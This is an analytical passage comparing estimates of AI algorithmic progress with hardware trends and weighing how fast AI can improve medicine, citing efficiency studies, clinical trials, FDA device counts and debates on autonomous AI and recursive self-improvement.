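Another objection, which Ho considers potentially devastating, is that the formula wrongly assumes every developer has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could greatly bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. The compute needed would then halve only about every six years, which is slower than chips improve on any of the measures in the previous section.

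Even taken at face value, Ho and colleagues' estimates attribute more of the progress to compute than to software. They calculate that better methods improved performance from 2014 to 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Over the same period, training compute doubled every six months, growing about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, it therefore accounted for a little under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. They caution that the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size.

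Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for better predictions. They assigned 60 to 95 percent to larger models and more text, and the rest to better methods. The share for methods fell from about 41 percent between a typical network of 2012 and one of 2016 to about 5 percent between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 a year later. They attribute the fall to a sharp rise in spending on compute after 2018, since they found no sign that methods were improving more slowly. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind ChatGPT. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, meaning that developers who kept the older designs would have needed 7.2 times the compute to do as well. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

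### Estimates from newer models

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from post-training, and doctors want correct answers rather than good predictions of the next word. Newer estimates therefore hold constant the score on question-answering and problem-solving benchmarks.

In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gave each model a single capability score, computed from results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relation:

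capability = k × log(compute) + b

The number k is how much a model's score rises as its compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. The estimate used three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each, and the average value of k was 0.168. When b is calculated from k for the most capable models at each date, it rises by 0.297 a year.

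If b rises by 0.297 in a year, k × log(compute) can fall by 0.297 without changing capability. The logarithm of compute then falls by 0.297/0.168, so compute shrinks by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. On this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every four and a half months.

This result depends heavily on k, and therefore on twelve models from one company. The first Llama family gives a fivefold reduction per year, Llama 2 a fourfold reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold reduction. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that k never changes, although better methods may save more at some scales than at others.

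A second calculation used the models with the highest b instead of the most capable models of their time, which may have owed their lead to computing power rather than good methods. The central estimate rose to a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

The main estimate is that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so software accounts for slightly more than half of the progress. In the earlier language-model data, it accounted for well under half. The periods and measures differ too much to tell whether software has become more important or its share is larger only because of the newer measure.

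Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He compared models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of well-known benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. On a weighted average of the lines, with weights he chose by judgment, it falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months.

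Scher calls this catch-up progress. It measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Followers have an advantage over pioneers because they know the level is attainable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The rate of catch-up therefore doesn't show how much better the best model would become if its developer spent a year improving the methods with the same compute. It is still useful in medicine for estimating how soon a smaller organization could train a model as good as today's best.

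Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. One of Scher's lines implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a 5^12-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold. But the gap reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies working in parallel, not a fivefold improvement in OpenAI's methods in one month. After weighing other evidence, Scher expects a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

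Ho reviewed the published estimates in February 2026, including one of about threefold a year by Whitfill and two colleagues. His best guess was a 10-fold reduction a year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He judged the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this direct comparison, Ho calculated a more modest gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

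The most recent summary, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), gives a lower figure. It pools four published estimates into a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. At that rate, the computing power needed for the same performance halves about every nine months. The summary includes the two studies by Besiroglu and his colleagues, a figure for the cost of running models, and a very low estimate of about 9 percent a year, but leaves out the Llama-based estimate and Scher's. The 9 percent estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, because most of the measured gains may depend on growing compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.

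### The falling price of a fixed capability

Hospitals and clinics seldom train large models. They pay a company to run one, and they care about the price of an answer that is good enough. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly that price falls. They multiplied historical prices per token, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to October 2025, by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Simpler comparisons use only the price per token, but a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive because it generates so many tokens before it answers.

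They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price, with one term for the benchmark score and one for the date. The date term gives the yearly fall in price for a constant score. Among models that offered the best combination of score and price when they appeared, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. They summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The estimate for a set of programming tasks was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval included the possibility of no fall.

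Prices can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with better methods. Companies cut their margins when competitors appear, and chips get cheaper. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that sellers have little room for a markup. The price of a fixed score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold in mathematics. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30 percent a year, or a factor of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43:

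4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

The remaining efficiency gain is about threefold a year. Dividing by the newer figure for chip prices from the previous section, 1.49, gives 3.1, so the choice of hardware trend matters little. The result depends much more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues used every open-weight model instead of only those with the best value for money, the gain on the science questions disappeared, and the gain in mathematics fell to 1.9-fold. They suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as quick responses, rather than cheap benchmark scores.

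The rate also depends on the level of performance. The price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A clinic that uses a chatbot for a simple task may therefore see its costs fall slowly, while the price of answers that until recently only the best models could give falls much faster. None of these benchmarks tests clinical work, so the rates are at best a rough guide to it. A buyer who always moves to the newest model may save nothing. The average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose during the study, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning.

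### How far the claim holds

The table converts every estimate to the same units. If a study gives its uncertainty in months, the last column converts it to a yearly factor.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | What falls | Fall per year | Halving time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI | AlexNet's performance on ImageNet | Training compute | 1.7 times | 16 months | Not given |
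| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training compute | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | Error in predicting text | Pre-training compute | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Error in predicting text | Pre-training compute | 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Score from 38 benchmarks | Training compute | 6 times | 4.6 months | 1 to 50 |
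| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best methods | Score from 38 benchmarks | Training compute | 9 times | 3.8 months | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, catch-up | Artificial Analysis score already reached | Training compute | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 200 (80%, his overall view) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price | Score on one benchmark | Price of running the model | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5 months | 2.4 to 26 (90%, science and mathematics) |
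| Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency | Score on one benchmark, open-weight models | Price with hardware gains removed | 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) |
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | Capability in general | All training compute | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Performance on a given task | Compute, for training or running | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.5 to 7.5 |

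If "hardware" means chips, the central estimates all support the claim. The chip measures in the previous section ranged from 1.36-fold to 1.62-fold growth a year, and the lowest central estimate in the table is 1.7. A typical halving time of eight or nine months is two to three times as fast as Moore's law. But the margins of error for Erdil and Besiroglu, for the NeurIPS version of the language-model study and for the Llama-based estimate all have low ends within the range of chip progress or below it. Software has probably improved faster than chips, but these studies don't rule out that it has only kept pace.

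The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar rates: the eight-month halving for language models, the threefold yearly gain from Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. The first covers text prediction between 2012 and 2023, the second covers the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025, and the third is an executive's impression, so each could be right or wrong regardless of the others. Several of the other estimates are not fully independent because they share authors and data. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which is a fairer summary of the literature than any single value.

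"Hardware" can also mean all the computing power that developers use, including what they gain by buying more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure. By the older estimates, software improves more slowly than that. If methods improve threefold a year, software supplies about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Its share rises to 53 percent with the Llama-based estimate of sixfold and 59 percent with Ho's best guess of tenfold.

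## The case that medicine sets its own pace

Before a better AI model can help patients, people have to collect data for the particular medical use, test the tool on patients, get permission to sell it, find someone to pay for it and fit it into a clinic's working day. A larger training run doesn't directly speed up any of these steps. If these steps set the pace, compute and software may grow as fast as the last two sections suggest while patients wait years for the benefit.

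The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in a 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from diffusion, in which organizations change how they work to benefit from them. Methods can improve within months, but they argue that diffusion takes decades because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of factories, which took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to rebuild them around it.

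Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, applies similar reasoning to health care in his book *Giant Leap*. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, he rates each use of AI by its feasibility and risk. Diagnosis combines high risk with low feasibility, so it is hard to hand over to AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, argues against Wachter and describes his forecast that the best care will come from physicians who use AI, while care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Wachter does think the pace can change. In a 2023 article with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, he expected generative AI to pay off in health care sooner than earlier computer systems had.

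In Harvard Medical School's *Machine healing*, Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, worries that "things might not change that much" unless doctors rethink how they have organized medicine. He also describes a benefit that needed no reorganization. As a student he spent two hours in a library finding papers about a puzzling patient, and he can now do that in 15 seconds on his phone.

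### Eroom's law

In drug development, computing and medical output have moved in opposite directions for decades. In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and colleagues counted how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. The researchers called this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts the total fall from 1950 to 2010 at a factor of about 100.

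Over the same period, many research tools became orders of magnitude cheaper, including gene sequencing, automated compound screening and computer-aided drug design. Each dollar of research spending paid for far more experiments but produced far fewer approved drugs. Approvals per dollar is a crude measure, because an approval in 2010 required much more evidence than one in 1960, but other measures of research productivity also fell.

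The 2012 paper proposed four causes. New drugs had to improve on old ones that already worked well. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies tended to add people and money to projects whether or not this helped. They also relied too much on brute force, screening huge numbers of molecules in laboratory tests that were poor predictors of what would work in people.

In his later essay, Scannell emphasizes most the growing stock of cheap, effective drugs whose patents have expired. These made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now, often at around a tenth of the original price. A company that wants to sell a new drug for high blood pressure must beat good medicines that cost very little. So research has shifted to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory models are poor.

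A laboratory model, such as a mouse, a dish of cells or a computer program, stands in for the patient. Its predictive validity is high if it ranks candidate drugs in the same order as tests in patients would. Scannell argues that predictive validity generally matters more than the ability to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. For example, if a mouse test has no relation to the human disease, a company that tests a hundred times as many compounds with it is still choosing at random.

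The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals, previously 20 to 30, have roughly doubled since, although the recovery is modest compared with the earlier fall. Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics, which has given researchers better models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. The new drugs therefore tend to have fewer potential patients each.

Scannell expects AI to help drug research only modestly in the near term. AI has made the most progress in chemistry, which seldom held drugs up. A program that predicted patients' responses would remove the real obstacle, but developers would have to train it on data from the same inadequate mice and cell cultures that researchers already use. He wrote this before the current generation of models, but his objection concerns missing data, which a larger network doesn't supply.

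Trials of AI-designed drugs fit his forecast so far. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, a higher rate than is usual in the industry. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the usual rate, though only about ten molecules had got that far. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients who had a scarring disease of the lungs, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but not a firm conclusion that the drug works.

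### Devices and doctors

The number of authorized devices seems to contradict the idea that medicine is slow. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices authorized for sale in the United States. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports ten authorizations in the first ten years, starting in 1995, and 253 in 2024 alone. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports six for 2015 and 295 for 2025, a doubling every 21 months. MedTech Dive counts 331 for 2025, the most in any year. Its count is probably higher because it used a later version of the list, and the FDA sometimes adds older devices.

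The FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices had 343 entries when it was released, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices*. It had 1,451 at the end of 2025 and 1,614 in the update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The latest decision in that update dates from late June, so the last 163 entries cover about half a year. At that rate, the list grows by a little over 20 percent a year and would take more than three years to double.

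The number of AI devices on the FDA's list doubled every 21 months for a decade, a pattern that resembles Moore's law, but the count doesn't measure what any of the devices can do. About 96 percent of the devices in FDA Law Blog's count were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company doesn't have to show any improvement. The count also depends on how companies describe their products, because the FDA finds devices for the list largely by looking for AI terms in public documents.

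Few companies had reported testing whether their devices help patients. An audit of 691 cleared devices, cited in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), found that randomized trials had been reported for 1.6 percent and patient outcomes for less than 1 percent. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the total. Most importantly for claims about ChatGPT, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

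In the American Medical Association's survey, 81 percent of physicians used AI in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023, according to AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). Nearly 1,700 physicians answered in January and February, and Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) adds that they reported an average of 2.3 uses each, up from 1.1. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026) instead interprets the 81 percent as the share whose organization uses AI in some way, and gives 72 percent for physicians with at least one known use. Even the lower figure is nearly double the 38 percent of 2023.

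This is much faster than the spread of electricity through factories, but most of the adoption has been in tasks where mistakes are easiest to catch. In the same survey, 39 percent of physicians used AI to summarize research and 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, which is the order Wachter's two axes would predict. The article also describes a poll by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99 percent wanted the final say over AI recommendations and none thought AI should manage even routine decisions without a physician's oversight. These figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a doctor who looks something up on a phone hasn't changed how the hospital works.

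### What the trials found

The best clinical evidence for AI is in reading medical images. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls more accurate image interpretation AI's most significant contribution to medicine to date, and cites randomized trials as evidence. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read each of the rest, all with the software's help.

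*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds because the earlier reading missed them or they grew quickly. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, which was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. The 12 percent reduction was not statistically significant, and if it is real, it means one fewer interval cancer for about every 4,800 women.

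Even the first of these results required a very large trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that after 80,033 women had taken part, the groups already differed by one cancer per 1,000, but the researchers could not rule out chance. Most women in a screening programme don't have cancer, so a study has to follow a great many women to learn anything about those who do.

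The results of using language models depend heavily on who uses them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists the main comparisons with physicians. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through six written cases. Those with their usual resources scored 74 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, with 92 physicians and five cases about what to do next, access to GPT-4 raised scores from 35.7 to 43.0 percent, close to the 43.7 percent that GPT-4 scored alone. So doctors can get nearly the full benefit of a model in some tasks. In both trials, the physicians read tidy summaries prepared in advance.

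Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some could use one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The chatbots on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. A better chatbot might ask for the missing symptoms, so some of this gap could close as models improve, but testing the chatbots alone did not reveal it.

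The best evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal, and only red interrupts the visit.

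*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

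Yet they write that the most critical bottleneck in health AI "is no longer better models", and Penda's history supports this. Simple reminders without AI, together with other efforts to improve quality, had earlier raised compliance with guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda also considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Because late advice is useless, Penda valued quick answers over the extra ability of slower reasoning models when it chose a model.

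*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of almost the same tool. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

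Those raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the clinics had very different shares of the two groups. One had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Clinicians' notes also improved, with the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

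Better hardware would probably have changed little in this trial. The model cost four US cents per patient. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it completely in only 20 percent of those cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in 28 percent.

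### The age of the evidence

By the time a study appears, developers have usually replaced the model it tested. The most widely reported comparison of AI and doctors, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024 and was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* gives the study's publication date as April 30, 2026.

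In one of six experiments, researchers gave the model notes on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, written when the patients first arrived. Hindustan Times reports that its diagnosis was exactly right or very close in 67 percent of cases (51 patients), compared with 55 percent (42) and 50 percent (38) for two attending physicians. Two other physicians judged the answers without knowing which came from the model, according to Fortune (2026). The model's advantage over the better doctor was nine patients in one hospital, so its true size is uncertain. The model also had an easier job than doctors normally do, because it only had to read notes. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, points out in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that physicians must also listen to the patient, and he calls for rigorous clinical trials.

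Other studies show similar or longer delays. The delays in the table start from the month the tested system became available. For MASAI, that was no later than the month enrolment began.

| Study | System tested | Available | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2024 | 19 months |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
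| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 | June 2026 | 25 months |
| MASAI, interval cancers | Transpara 1.7 | April 2021 or earlier | January 2026 | 57 months or more |

If AI doubled in ability every year, as Pearl claims, the newest models would have been three times as powerful as o1-preview when Brodeur's study came out. The newest mammography software would have been about 27 times as powerful as the version used in MASAI. That trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

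Mammography results can be used to check that prediction. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1 on the same Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are harder to detect, the share was 44.5 percent with the new version and 45.0 percent with the old. Programs from other companies reach about the same overall accuracy, and the researchers suggest that software working alone may be close to the best accuracy it can reach. Older evidence on mammography software has hardly gone out of date, but older evidence on language models may have, since the step from GPT-4 to reasoning models was much larger.

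Waiting for patients' outcomes explains only part of the delay. In the Kenyan trial, about 11 months passed between the release of GPT-4o and the first patient. Enrolment took less than three months, each patient was followed for two weeks, and publication took another 11 months. Researchers and journals could shorten most of this delay without lowering the standard of proof. MASAI is different because researchers can't count the cancers that appear between two screening rounds until the interval is over.

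Regulators have also tried to reduce the delay caused by companies having to apply again for each update to an AI device. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025 on plans that let a company get specified changes approved in advance.

### The reply from biology

Dario Amodei accepts that slow experiments, missing data and human rules limit what intelligence can achieve, but he still expects medicine to speed up enormously. In his October 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace, he predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He believes that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, drive most progress in biology, and that a much larger number of capable researchers could make such discoveries far more often. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs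 work only slightly, and that researchers can quickly confirm the benefit of highly effective treatments such as the Covid-19 vaccines.

Statistics support him on that last point. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients that a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average risk of a bad outcome across the two groups, and *d* is the difference in risk the trial should be able to detect. The 16 comes from the usual standards, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. In the Kenyan trial, the best estimate of the benefit was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a drop of that size, from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, a trial would need about 11,000 patients per group, more than twice as many as took part. To detect a drop twice as large, from 2.0 to 1.0 percent, it would need about 2,400 per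 group, less than a quarter as many.

The formula gives the number of patients a trial needs, but not how long the trial must run. If a drug is meant to prevent dementia in 60-year-olds, a trial of even a perfect drug has to run until people in the untreated group begin to fall ill, unless doctors find an early biological sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei hopes that AI will find such signs. Scannell's evidence suggests that drug researchers have lacked them for the diseases that remain. Amodei's forecast implies that biology would move about ten times as fast as before, which is modest compared with the 15-fold rise in effective compute in a single year that the round figures earlier gave.

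### The reply from autonomous AI

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser on health policy, thinks the slow results come from keeping doctors in charge. In August 2026, he and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in five kinds of mental work, ranging from taking a patient's history to managing chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel and one of the co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, repeated the prediction that September in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

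His reasoning is that a doctor who checks an AI system can remove errors but can also add them. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, he told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making a mistake than correcting one. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor wrongly changes. Then the doctor and the AI together get this share of cases wrong:

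combined error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The doctor makes things worse if *f* is greater than c × e / (1 − e). At 99.9 percent accuracy, even a doctor who catches every error does net harm if they spoil more than one right answer in 1,000. But o1-preview was right or close in only 67 percent of the Boston emergency cases. At that level, a doctor who catches just 30 percent of the errors can spoil nearly 15 percent of the right answers before doing net harm. Emanuel's conclusion therefore depends on a level of accuracy that no study described here has shown in real emergency patients.

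Several results support his view. Doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone in Goh's first trial, and clinicians in a Kenyan trial often ignored good advice from AI. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily mean better care. He cites the same Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. That trial can't settle the dispute, because it had no group of patients treated by AI alone.

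Epocrates, a drug-reference service for clinicians, points out that two of the four JAMA authors have a commercial stake in the outcome. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Their forecast is also only about when systems will be ready for use, which can be long before anyone uses them. Epocrates notes that US insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability law assume a human supervisor.

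Past forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon displace radiologists. But Theo Zanos, who heads the AI division of the hospital group Northwell Health, says "we are lacking radiologists more than ever" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Rules can still change faster than the profession expects. Fortune reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician's involvement, although some physicians have warned that this could put patients at risk.

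## The case that AI is speeding up its own progress

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

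Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything. People who hold the position today start with systems that do part of AI researchers' work, writing code and running experiments. In their account, this research produces better software, which developers use to train better models, and those models take on more of the research. The experiments need computing power, but developers can complete each step without waiting for a new chip factory.

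OpenAI described a small version of this loop when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Its team used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones, according to a company passage quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would mean that an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* states that AI has not reached that point and may never do so, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

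### Three different claims

People who say that AI is speeding up its own progress may mean that AI helps researchers, that models now improve faster because of this help, or that the speed-up reinforces itself and grows without limit. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as support for another. According to CSET, some observers think Good's loop is beginning in today's laboratories, while others think people are using a new tool in work they still direct.

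Help for researchers may do little for the overall pace, because research includes tasks that AI has not made faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here *s* is the share of working time spent on the tasks that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster those tasks become. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the researcher's overall speed. Anthropic already has this problem, because Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

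A faster pace alone doesn't show that the speed-up sustains itself. For that, each round of better software has to help the next round enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### What the companies measured

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models and measured their own work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

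Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra code also went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, didn't advance AI research by four years.

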